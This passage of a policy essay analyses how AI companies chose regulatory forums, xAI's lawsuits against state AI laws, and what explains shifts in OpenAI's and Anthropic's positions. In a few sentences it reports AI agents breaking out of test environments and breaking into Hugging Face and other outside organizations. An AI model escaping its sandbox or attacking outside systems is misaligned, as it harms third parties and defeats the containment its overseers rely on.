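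Proving an agreement is harder, because executives can separately express the same opinion without agreeing to do anything, though courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt other companies. A joint request for a legally required slowdown would probably be protected, but a private promise to delay the next model would not. The companies in the lawsuit would have had a strong reason to break such a promise, because Meta and the Chinese developers were not part of the alleged deal and could have used the time to catch up.

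Companies that were already colluding would have little reason to draw attention to it by requesting a waiver. But a waiver could let competitors legally discuss when to release their products, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) consulted for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Much depends on what the waiver would cover. Developers can share a method for detecting a dangerous ability without discussing prices or release dates. But in the slowdown Hassabis proposes, his standards body would coordinate the pace of the leading developers. Federal oversight would make the arrangement easier to defend than a private deal, but the arrangement would also give the companies that pay for the body a say in how fast their competitors could move.

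## Do companies simply seek out the friendliest forum?

A company that dislikes one regulator doesn't need to capture it if another body can decide the matter instead. Lawyers call it forum shopping when a party to a dispute chooses whichever eligible court it expects to rule in its favor. The idea extends easily to AI rules, where the forum could also be Congress, a state legislature or the EU.

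In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described a broader version of forum shopping, which they called venue shopping. Groups that lose in one institution take their issue to another. Opponents of nuclear power, for example, got little from the federal agency and congressional committee that promoted it, but did better elsewhere, including in the courts. Baumgartner and Jones also argued that the way people see an issue helps determine who gets to decide it. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, it presented dangerous models as a national security problem, which suggests federal regulation. It presents teenagers' use of chatbots as a child safety issue, which states are used to handling.

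The friendliest institution is not always worth lobbying. The business scholars Guy Holburn and Richard Vanden Bergh argued in a 2004 article that a company should lobby the "pivotal" institution, the one that could change the result. A developer might find Texas legislators more sympathetic than Californian ones, but only California, Congress and the courts can change California's law. Similarly, when OpenAI wanted a milder RAISE Act, the person to persuade was Governor Hochul, because the legislature had already passed the bill and she could refuse to sign it.

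### What the theory predicts

Suppose a company wants a rule with strictness 1 on the scale from the second section, which means publishing or reporting. California is about to pass a bill at 2. The company thinks that if it persuades California to leave the matter to Congress, there is a 30% chance of a federal law at 1 and a 70% chance of no rule, which counts as 0. California's bill is 1 point from what the company wants, while the federal route is 0.7 points away on average, so the company says Congress should decide.

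The next year California offers a bill at exactly 1, and the company supports it. The company still wants the same rule, but its choice of forum has changed because it expects a different result in California.

A company seeking the friendliest forum would have kept the same aims but changed which forum it preferred. One that believed on principle that only Congress should regulate AI would have given the same answer both years, and one that had come to see AI as more dangerous would have asked for a stricter rule, perhaps from the same forum.

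A company that wants strict rules could seek out a strict forum, so the friendliest forum is not necessarily the laxest. The prediction that companies seek out the friendliest forum also means little unless someone estimates the likely result in each forum before looking at the company's choice. Otherwise, any choice can be read as evidence that the company expected the best result there.

### Forum and strictness since 2023

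The table lists where each company wanted rules made, with the strictness of what it supported in brackets where the record allows a score.

| Company | 2023 | August 2024 | 2025 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | New federal agency (3) | Federal government (1); opposed California's bill | Federal government, with state laws displaced (0) | Congress (2) and Illinois (2); opposed the Massachusetts proposal |
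| Anthropic | No clear position | California, cautiously (2) | Congress (1) and California (1) | Congress (up to 3) and Massachusetts (2) |
| Google | Existing federal agencies | Critical of California's bill | Congress; reportedly backed the moratorium (0) | Opposed the Massachusetts proposal |
| Microsoft | New government agency (3) | No clear position | Congress; reportedly backed the moratorium (0) | No clear position |
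| Meta | No clear position | Critical of California's bill | Congress; reportedly backed the moratorium (0) | No clear position |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No clear position | Opposed California's bill | Congress; backed the moratorium (0) | Groups it funds split over Illinois |
| xAI | Federal "referee" (Musk) | California (2) (Musk) | Signed the EU code's safety chapter; sued California | Federal courts |

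OpenAI's record is nearly the reverse of the prediction, because its preferred forum changed less than what it asked for. It wanted the federal government to take the lead at every date, while the strictness of its requests fell from 3 to 1 to 0 and then rose to 2.

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz were more consistent on substance, resisting new duties on developers wherever anyone proposed them. That isn't really forum shopping either, since a company that wants no rule can oppose each proposal in turn. Anthropic changed both its aims and its forums.

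xAI comes closest to the predicted pattern. Musk supported SB 1047, and xAI signed the safety chapter of the European code, but the company refused the chapter on copyright and has sued over rules on training data and on what its models produce. So it seems to accept safety duties and reject the others, whichever government imposes them. One caution is that Musk was posting for himself in 2024. Another is that a company usually sues only after it has failed to stop a law, so the stage of the process may explain the move to court as well as shopping does.

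SB 53 is a useful test because the forum was the same as for SB 1047 but the content was much lighter. OpenAI went from opposing SB 1047 to staying neutral on SB 53 and then praising it. Meta also warmed to California's approach, but Andreessen Horowitz did not. In its 2024 letter, OpenAI objected to California as the regulator, but its later behavior suggests that content mattered more to it than it admitted then. That behavior is consistent with forum shopping, although a company that cared only about content would have done the same.

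### Is the constant who drafts the rule?

Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, offers another way to reconcile OpenAI's positions, suggesting that "who holds the pen" stays the same.

Some evidence supports the view that companies simply seek out the friendliest forum. OpenAI sponsored its own ballot measure on children's safety, and it supplied its own narrow definition of a serious incident when it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Anthropic wrote a complete federal bill.

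But OpenAI also unexpectedly endorsed Illinois's audits, and it endorsed a California companion chatbot bill that legislators had written. Anthropic supports a Massachusetts text that came out of the state's Senate. Companies may have suggested wording for any of these, and outsiders would seldom know.

A fair test of whether a company's position depends on having helped write a bill would compare its responses to two equally strict bills, only one of which it had helped write. The record so far contains no clean pair. Nearly every lobbyist would rather write a rule than have one imposed, so this preference explains little unless a company rejects a rule it would have accepted if it had written the rule itself.

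### Courts as a forum

A court can suspend a law, strike it down or leave it in place, but it can't write a milder one. A company that sues over a state law is therefore asking for strictness 0 on that subject, at least until legislators pass another law.

xAI has sued three states in federal court. It had little room to shop among courts, because it was suing state attorneys general. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against Colorado, for example, gives the attorney general's residence there as one reason the case belongs in that court.

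| State law | What it does | Date xAI sued | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Requires public summaries of training data | December 29, 2025 | Judge refused to suspend the law; appeal pending |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Requires care to prevent discrimination by AI systems | April 9, 2026 | State agreed not to enforce it for now; no ruling on the law |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | Bans AI tools that make realistic nude images from ordinary ones | July 27, 2026 | Judge refused to suspend the law; xAI appealed |

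### California's training-data law

AB 2013 requires developers to disclose general information, such as where their data came from and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague.

The free speech claim matters most, and it depends on how closely the court examines the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests:

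- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive this.
- Under an intermediate test for commercial speech, the law must directly serve a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- Under the most lenient test, the state can require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures if they are reasonably related to its interest and not too burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive.

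In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal chose the intermediate test and refused to suspend the law. He reasoned that the summaries were commercial speech because they could help customers compare models, but said it was too early to decide whether California had asked for more than it needed. He criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), but thought the company might still win later.

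xAI made its case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on November 18. The court had published no decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* California told the court that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page about its brief in the case, makes a related argument: large companies control information about their systems, and laws like this one can loosen that control.

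A broad ruling could also threaten the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, since all three require companies to publish information. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which backs California, said xAI's chances were "probably pretty low" but the stakes were high.

SB 53 could even be the harder law to defend. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to demand facts instead of judgments. A list of data sources is mostly fact, while an assessment of catastrophic risk is a judgment. The Ninth Circuit has already blocked a law that made online businesses assess risks to children. California could reply that SB 53 requires companies to publish their own safety policies, not to adopt the state's view of the risks.

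One successful lawsuit could therefore undo more state regulation than years of lobbying in separate capitals. OpenAI and Anthropic have not sued over AB 2013 and are working to comply with it, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) from CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law. But they would benefit from a broad ruling for xAI without paying for the lawsuit or annoying California, so their decision not to sue is weak evidence that they want the law to survive.

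### Colorado and Minnesota

xAI's complaint against Colorado makes four main claims: the law compels speech, regulates business outside the state, is too vague, and violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on April 24 on equal protection alone. It was the first time the federal government had joined a lawsuit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). The department's argument runs roughly as follows:

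1. A developer could be liable when its system produces different results for different groups, even if nobody intended that.
2. To avoid liability, the developer would have to measure results by race, sex and other traits, then adjust the system.
3. Adjusting results by race is itself discrimination, so the state would be requiring what the Constitution forbids.
4. The law also exempts systems used to increase diversity, so it permits some discrimination and punishes the rest.

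A defender of the law could point out that it covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact. On that reading, Colorado was asking companies to take care not to break existing anti-discrimination rules. No judge has decided between these readings.

Almost at once, xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the court to put the case on hold because legislators might change the law. Under the court's order, Colorado can't punish violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to suspend the law (Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*).

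The pause also covers the milder law that replaced the original. xAI doesn't have to file its request until 28 days after Weiser finishes writing the new law's rules (Chambers (2026), *Artificial Intelligence 2026*). Weiser scheduled a hearing on those rules for October 26, and the new law takes effect in January 2027 (Mills (2026), *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

This is the best result xAI has had in any court, and it came from an agreement instead of a ruling. Colorado was an unusually willing opponent. Weiser had called the law "really problematic" in August 2025, and Governor Polis's working group had proposed dropping the duty to prevent discrimination three weeks before xAI sued. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but state officials were already backing away from the law.

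xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department supported xAI in that case too (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The judge refused to block the ban on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. He did not discuss whether the company's free speech claim was likely to succeed (*X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, on the case-tracking site AI Challenge Watch). But he found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*).

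Forum shopping could explain the timing of xAI's lawsuit against California, but the start date of the state's law would explain it just as well. xAI sued 18 days after Trump's order of December 11, 2025, which improved companies' prospects in court by promising federal lawsuits against state AI laws. It also sued three days before the law was due to take effect on January 1.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

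The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Courts have long read into this an unwritten limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even when Congress has passed no law. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, made Andreessen Horowitz's case that some state AI laws break it. They divide the limit into three principles:

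- A state may not favor its own businesses over those of other states.
- A state may not burden interstate commerce in a way that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. Lawyers call this Pike balancing, after a 1970 case.
- A state may not control business that takes place entirely outside its borders.

Perault and Ramaswamy rely on the second and third. A developer might train a model in Texas and never deal with a New Yorker, yet have duties under New York's law because somebody else used the model there. This is a particular problem for developers of open models, who can't control where people run them.

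The biggest obstacle to the argument is a 2023 Supreme Court decision upholding California's ban on the sale of pork from cruelly confined animals, wherever farmers raised them. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it changes behavior elsewhere. Farmers could change all their barns, set some aside for California, or stop selling there.

Perault and Ramaswamy answer that small AI developers lack these options because they can't easily build separate products or pass on the cost. They also point out that six justices wanted to keep Pike balancing, and that in 2025 an appeals court struck down a Minnesota law controlling the price of insulin sold outside the state. NetChoice similarly objects that Colorado's law could reach a developer with no presence in the state if its system affected a single resident.

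The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argued in a 2023 article on state regulation of the internet that online companies can usually tell where their users are, so they can often follow each state's rules in that state. This works well for chatbot settings and less well for training, which happens once for all users. But a company that doesn't release its model's weights has much the same choices as a pork producer. It can follow a state's rules everywhere, build a separate version for that state or leave the state.

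The details of the state laws also weaken the argument. Colorado's law covered only developers doing business in the state, although Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that it had no provision limiting it to conduct or sales there. xAI stated in its complaint that the law applies to it because it does business in Colorado. The revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act address most of the concern about small developers. The concern about open models is stronger because it also applies to a large company like Meta.

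Perault and Ramaswamy include discrimination among the harms that states should police. Colorado's law was about discrimination, so their objection to the law must be to its method, which put paperwork and a duty of care on developers instead of punishing people who discriminate.

None of xAI's three lawsuits has produced a ruling on the dormant Commerce Clause. The California suit relies on other parts of the Constitution, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), and the Minnesota suit is about free speech. The Justice Department joined the Colorado suit without raising the clause, but the law that let it join covers only equal protection, so the omission doesn't suggest that it doubts the argument.

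If courts accepted the argument while Congress did nothing, the laws they struck down would have no replacement, so an argument about who should regulate would also have led to no regulation on those points. Andreessen Horowitz does want Congress to govern the national AI market, but the argument could succeed in court even if Congress never did so.

### OpenAI's two routes

Chris Lehane lobbies states on OpenAI's behalf to pass matching laws, while the company's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future, which campaigns for preemption. OpenAI says Brockman's political donations are his own, not the company's.

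Both goals lead to preemption, since reverse federalism ends with exclusive federal rules, but they conflict over what should happen until then. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, although OpenAI supports the amended version. However, a campaign that makes legislators nervous about strict bills also helps keep state laws alike, which is what Lehane wants.

Showing that OpenAI and the group plan together would take more than a shared interest. Useful evidence would include:

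- messages or meetings in which OpenAI staff discussed the group's targets
- consultants who worked for both on the same state bills
- company money, directly or through a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors
- spending that repeatedly changed soon after OpenAI changed its position on a bill

Election law is unlikely to reveal such evidence, because its limits on coordination mainly concern candidates and parties. A company can generally talk to a super PAC without reporting it.

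The public record is mixed. Build American AI, the group's advocacy arm, followed OpenAI in supporting Illinois's SB 315, but only after the bill had passed, so its support was a weak commitment. The attacks on Bores suggest the opposite. An equally simple explanation is that Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz have similar views, and that OpenAI has not asked its president to stop.

### Cases that count against the theory

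Anthropic's behavior in 2026 is the main evidence against the idea that companies simply seek out the friendliest forum. It could have asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois, as OpenAI did, but it supported the stricter text instead. A year earlier it had opposed the moratorium, the laxest option available. OpenAI's request that California strengthen SB 53 doesn't fit the idea either.

A company that shops for the friendliest forum should want the same rule everywhere and change only where it asks for it. Anthropic asked for different rules in different places. Its leaked federal bill was weaker on outside evaluators than the Massachusetts text it supported in public. Its aims also became much stricter within about a year. Both facts weaken the argument that Anthropic wants strict rules and looks for forums that will provide them.

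The new Congress will provide a better test, because the prediction can be made in advance. Democratic control makes a weak federal ceiling less likely. If companies seek the friendliest forum, those that want light rules should put more effort into the courts, the White House and state capitals, and talk less about one national standard. If they keep asking Congress for a ceiling even as the likely version gets stricter, uniformity probably matters more to them than a friendly forum.

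## Do uncertainty, incidents or changed beliefs explain when positions shifted?

A company can choose the friendliest level of government only if it can predict what each level will do, which was often difficult. In 2025 Congress briefly seemed likely to halt state AI laws, as Gundani (2025) recalls in *AI Regulation and Federalism*, but the Senate then voted 99 to 1 against doing so. Companies may have changed their positions as they learned which rules were likely. They may also have changed them because they learned that their models were more dangerous than they had thought, or because they were worried about voters, staff or investors.

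### Strategic uncertainty and known risk

A company faces a known risk when it can estimate the odds. The hypothetical company in the previous section thought Congress had a 30% chance of passing a mild law, so it could compare that prospect with California's bill.

A company faces strategic uncertainty when it can't foresee what rules will result from its choice of forum or how its rivals will respond. It can't reliably estimate the odds because the result depends on legislators and competitors who are reacting to the company. When OpenAI endorsed Illinois's audit bill in May 2026, it could not know whether Massachusetts would copy Illinois or go further, or that Anthropic would support the stricter version.

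The federal government was no easier to predict. Its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 effectively forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). That week Fortune (2026) quoted David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, who expected the two sides to make up within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later.

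### Why companies may resist a rule that would help them

In Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, businesses opposed opening the economy to trade, but became the policy's strongest defenders after authoritarian governments imposed it. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) argued that this happened because nobody could tell beforehand which companies would benefit.

The same thing could happen with AI companies. Suppose a federal audit law would be worth $30 million each to six of ten developers and would cost the other four $30 million each. Four developers already know they will gain. The remaining six know only that two of them will gain and four will lose, so each expects to lose $10 million on average. All six oppose the law, and it fails by six to four. If Congress passed it anyway, the two who gained would find out, and six of the ten developers would then defend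 the law.

Nobody in this example is irrational or unusually cautious. Uncertainty can also lead companies to support a law that turns out to hurt most of them. But companies learn how a law affects them only if it passes, and they can then ask for its repeal. Uncertainty therefore tends to keep existing rules in place.

This argument covers only part of strategic uncertainty. Fernandez and Rodrik assumed that everyone knew a reform's total effect and was unsure only about who would gain. AI companies are also unsure of an audit law's total effect, and they have to guess how their rivals will respond to it.

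OpenAI's response to California's SB 53 resembles the trade cases because the company didn't support the bill but later praised the law. However, it did so before the law took effect in January 2026, so experience with complying can't explain the praise. Illinois is closer to the trade cases, because by May 2026 OpenAI had followed California's rules for more than four months, and most of the Illinois bill copied them.

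### What strategic uncertainty predicts

If strategic uncertainty explains when positions shifted, we would expect companies to have been vague at first, worked in several forums at once, and changed position soon after news about which rules were likely.

Uncertainty about future laws only partly explains companies' early positions. In 2023 no company said whether a federal rule should displace state laws, which fits that explanation. But Altman asked for licenses and a new agency when nobody knew what Congress or the states would do, and he became vaguer later.

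OpenAI certainly hedged across levels of government. Six weeks after the Senate vote, it asked California's governor to accept federal or European commitments in place of state requirements (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). By the summer of 2026, it was supporting state laws, asking Congress for mandatory testing and proposing an international forum. A company would do this if it couldn't tell which level would act first. However, letters and endorsements commit a company to little, and one that wanted mild rules everywhere might have done the same.

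### Shocks and shifts

The table lists the main events that could have changed a company's position, along with four changes in what OpenAI and Anthropic asked for.

| Date | Event | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | Senate removes the moratorium | News about rules |
| August 11, 2025 | OpenAI asks California to accept other governments' frameworks | Shift |
| Late February 2026 | Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Government action |
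| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability | News about danger, and soon about rules |
| Mid-May 2026 | OpenAI endorses Illinois's SB 315 | Shift |
| June 1, 2026 | Anthropic confidentially files for a stock listing | Listing |
| June 4, 2026 | House members release the Great American AI Act | News about rules |
| June 10, 2026 | Anthropic calls for rules beyond transparency | Shift |
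| June 12, 2026 | Export controls on Anthropic's models | Government action |
| Late July 2026 | OpenAI reveals that its models broke into Hugging Face | News about danger |
| August 21, 2026 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | Shift |
| October 26, 2026 | Anthropic publishes its listing documents | Listing |
| November 3, 2026 | Democrats win Congress | News about rules |

The next table measures how long each shift came after earlier events, and lists the events that came too late to cause it.

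| Shift | Time since earlier events | Too late to be the cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's letter to California | 41 days after the Senate vote | Every event in 2026 |
| OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 | Two to seven weeks after Mythos; ten and a half months after the Senate vote | The House draft, the break-in |
| Anthropic's call for stricter rules | Six days after the House draft; nine days after its confidential filing; six to ten weeks after Mythos; about 15 weeks after the Pentagon's decision | The export controls, the break-in |
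| OpenAI's request on SB 53 | About four weeks after news of the break-in | Anthropic's public filing |

In 2026, a short gap between a shock and a company's change of position proves little. Roughly three-quarters of the days between the Pentagon's decision and the midterms fell within six weeks after one of the shocks in the table, so a company that changed its position on a random day would usually seem to be reacting to something. It is more useful to ask which events came before the change and whether the company's new request was related to them.

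### OpenAI's turn to the states

OpenAI changed its approach in Illinois within about a month. On April 17, 2026, Fortune (2026) described OpenAI as the backer of SB 3444, which would have protected developers from some lawsuits. Experts told the magazine that the bill was unlikely to pass. By the week before May 20, OpenAI had endorsed SB 315 and its outside audits, according to Politico.

The Hugging Face break-in can't explain that step. OpenAI revealed it about ten weeks after the endorsement, and the governor had already signed the bill on July 6, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). But The Next Web reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out of their test environment for months before the hack, so staff could in principle have known of the danger in May. OpenAI's records of when staff first noticed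 would show whether they did.

Mythos came early enough to have influenced OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois audits, but those audits check whether a company follows its own safety policy. Someone alarmed by a model's hacking ability would more likely have asked for tests of the model. OpenAI asked Congress for such tests on June 2, so Mythos may have influenced that proposal more than the endorsement.

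Lehane's explanation, that large Democratic states were going to regulate AI anyway, is close to strategic uncertainty. He also hoped that fairly strong state rules would help reverse growing public opposition to AI, which suggests public pressure played a part.

But this explanation fits the timing only loosely. California and New York had enacted their laws by December 2025, five months before the Illinois endorsement. President Trump's order against state laws, also in December, should have pushed OpenAI back toward federal regulation, at least for a while, but it didn't. OpenAI may have doubted that the order would work, as many lawyers did.

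Illinois records could help, because people and companies can file slips stating their position on a bill before a committee hears it. If OpenAI filed a slip opposing audits in March and then supported them in May, the slip would narrow down when its position changed. OpenAI's suggested amendments would show whether it accepted the audits reluctantly.

### Mythos and Anthropic's beliefs

In December 2025 Anthropic was still asking for a federal transparency standard, which scores 1 on the strictness scale. Six months later it asked for mandatory outside testing and government power to block dangerous models. In an essay published with Anthropic's proposals, Amodei wrote that Mythos had proved "beyond doubt" that AI models were now strategically important to countries. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which need federal approval before they carry passengers. He also thought biological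 risks might soon follow cyber risks.

Amodei's account is plausible. Anthropic built Mythos, so its staff saw the evidence first. The company also wanted a power to block models, and pointed out at the time that this went beyond the existing proposals in Congress. If it had only been adjusting to the likely rules, it would probably have asked for something close to the House draft from the week before.

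Much of what Anthropic asked for was not new, though. An earlier Anthropic post on third-party testing had argued for testing every developer of frontier systems, and compared this to the safety rules for food, medicine and cars. In August 2024 Anthropic cautiously favored SB 1047, which included outside audits. So Mythos can't be what first convinced Anthropic that outsiders should check its models.

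Amodei gives two reasons for Anthropic's caution in between. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear, so a detailed law might have targeted the wrong ones. It was also hard to persuade most policymakers to do anything, and transparency laws "felt like all that was possible". The second reason is about politics rather than danger, and it suggests that Anthropic changed its request partly because it thought others were now ready to listen.

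The White House had dismissed the national security risks of AI for months, but after Mythos it ordered a voluntary testing program led by the National Security Agency. Senior officials also considered mandatory licensing. Rep. Lori Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to support the House bill. Mythos changed both the evidence about danger and the likely rules at almost the same time, so the dates can't show how much each affected companies' positions.

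Drafts of Anthropic's framework could show whether changed beliefs explain when its position shifted. If the company was already drafting a power to block models before it tested Mythos, the tests didn't change its mind about policy. If the power first appeared in a draft shortly after an alarming test result, changed beliefs would be the better explanation.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in is the best explanation for OpenAI's request on SB 53. On July 15, shortly before the break-in became public, Lehane listed three things that every state law should contain and warned against going beyond them. Thirty-seven days later, OpenAI asked California to go beyond them by covering models in training. The conduct that OpenAI wanted developers to watch for, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, closely matches what OpenAI's models had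 done to Hugging Face. The break-in is also the only shock in the table between the two dates.

Other events that summer were also relevant. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force companies to disclose such attacks, 18 days before OpenAI made its own request. OpenAI also said in August that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and it paused some work on the model.

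Commentators mostly agree that the break-in prompted the request but disagree about why. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider thought OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. A Google DeepMind employee he interviewed called the breakouts a wake-up call. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the request could also help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it favored safe development.

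OpenAI had already paid for stronger safeguards in its own tests, which is some evidence that it was sincere. But it had not said whether it would monitor models in training if California refused to require it. An internal report on the break-in that recommended a new law would also suggest sincerity, while a publicity plan that came before the engineers' findings would support Dixit's explanation.

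OpenAI moved further in the same direction on September 9, when it endorsed four California bills, according to Nair (2026), who thought the break-in had clearly sped up the change. One required independent risk assessments and another set standards for AI auditors. The endorsements weaken the idea that the August request was a single gesture, although it is easy to endorse a bill that is waiting for a governor's signature.

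Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic's models broke into three outside organizations, and Meta disclosed a breakout of its own within days of OpenAI. Anthropic already supported stricter laws, so its position could shift less. Meta is the better comparison, and the public record contains no request from it for a stricter law afterward. But Meta's breakout attracted less attention than the attack on Hugging Face, so the comparison isn't exact.

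### Stock listings

A company about to sell shares might want to look responsible. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially filed to go public, nine days before it called for stricter rules. OpenAI had also filed by June, though its listing is now expected in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Both companies have a strong reason to please investors because their revenue is not keeping up with their spending, as Primack (2026) notes in *Anthropic files for its IPO*.

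The nine-day gap is weaker evidence than it seems. Preparing a listing and writing a detailed legislative proposal each take months, so Anthropic must have been working on both well before June.

A listing could also push a company in the opposite direction. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* points out that investors might decide Anthropic was too cautious if OpenAI released a stronger model first. Anthropic's weaker federal bill leaked in the same month that the company published its listing documents, which would also fit the theory. But a theory that can explain both a stricter public plan and a weaker private one is hard to test.

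Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. The warning counts slightly against the idea that the company took up safety regulation only to impress investors. It isn't stronger evidence because companies list almost every conceivable risk to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's list ran to 94 pages.

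SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. xAI sued Colorado over its AI law two months before the listing and sued Minnesota the month after it, so the listing evidently didn't make it friendlier toward state regulation. Anthropic, by comparison, sells mainly to businesses, which may care more about a supplier's reputation for safety than SpaceX's customers do.

Companies have to publish their confidential drafts before marketing shares to investors, so researchers should be able to compare Anthropic's June draft with the October version. If the June draft already warned about the company's new policy, the people preparing the listing knew about the policy in advance, but that would not prove they had asked for it.

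### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon's decision in late February came about 15 weeks before Anthropic's shift, but the dispute between them can't easily explain the direction of the change. Anthropic asked Congress to give the government more power, while one would expect a company in a dispute with the government to want it to have less.

The dispute may explain some of the details. Amodei wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and the leaked bill would have required the Commerce Department to win in court before blocking a model. But Anthropic had worried about vague agency powers since SB 1047. A version of its framework from before February would show whether the dispute led Anthropic to add these safeguards or only to make them stricter.

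A federal court in California ruled on August 27 that the Pentagon's decision was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). But on September 25 an appeals court upheld a parallel decision under a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Neither ruling seems to have changed what Anthropic asked Congress for.

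### Public and staff pressure

Public anger affected state politicians. In Utah, Rep. Doug Fiefia abandoned a broad AI bill under pressure from the industry and the White House. He then defeated a state senator backed by Leading the Future and now plans to revive the bill, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, which summarizes a Politico report. The same report found that technology lobbyists had largely stopped trying to prevent state laws and were asking for consistent ones instead.

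Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) reports that ads about holding technology companies accountable ran in 136 races for federal office or governor, compared with two such ads between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against these companies, so it had an incentive to make the number look large. Many of the ads were about data centers or the cost of living, so they are better evidence of anger at the industry than of support for frontier safety laws.

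Public pressure is hard to separate from strategic uncertainty, because angry voters also change which laws are likely to pass. A company might respond to voters directly, to protect its reputation, or only to the legislators those voters elect. Dated copies of a company's private polling would help show which. If OpenAI changed its position after a bad poll but before any legislator had responded, reputation would be the better explanation.

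Pressure from employees may also have influenced companies' positions. In July 2026, 1,134 AI insiders, including the DeepMind employee who spoke to Dixit, asked the federal government for a way to slow the AI race. But Google opposed the Massachusetts proposal two months later, so pressure from its employees was not enough to make it support that law. A count of signatures by employer, with the dates of any meetings between staff and executives, would show whether OpenAI and Anthropic faced more of this pressure than Google did.

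### The midterms

None of the four shifts came after the Democratic victory in the 2026 midterms, in which at least seven Republican Senate seats changed hands (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). But companies know the date of an election in advance and can prepare for the likely winner.

Two days before the vote, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that OpenAI had been collecting policy proposals since August to release after the election. The proposals included mandatory "speed limits" for the most powerful models and a harder push in Congress. Lehane attributed OpenAI's priorities to rapidly advancing capabilities and did not mention the parties.

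August was also the month after the break-in, so the starting date fits both explanations. The August versions of the proposals would help decide between them. The break-in is the better explanation if those versions already contained mandatory limits, and the election is the better explanation if OpenAI added the limits in October, when a Democratic victory looked likely.

The 2026 midterms have made parts of AI policy harder to predict, because the new Congress and the president, who can veto its bills, disagree about how strict AI rules should be. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advice from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, tells companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and state attorneys general. If strategic uncertainty matters, companies that follow this advice should take vaguer positions in early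 2027 and more specific ones once a bill looks likely to pass.

### The companies that barely moved

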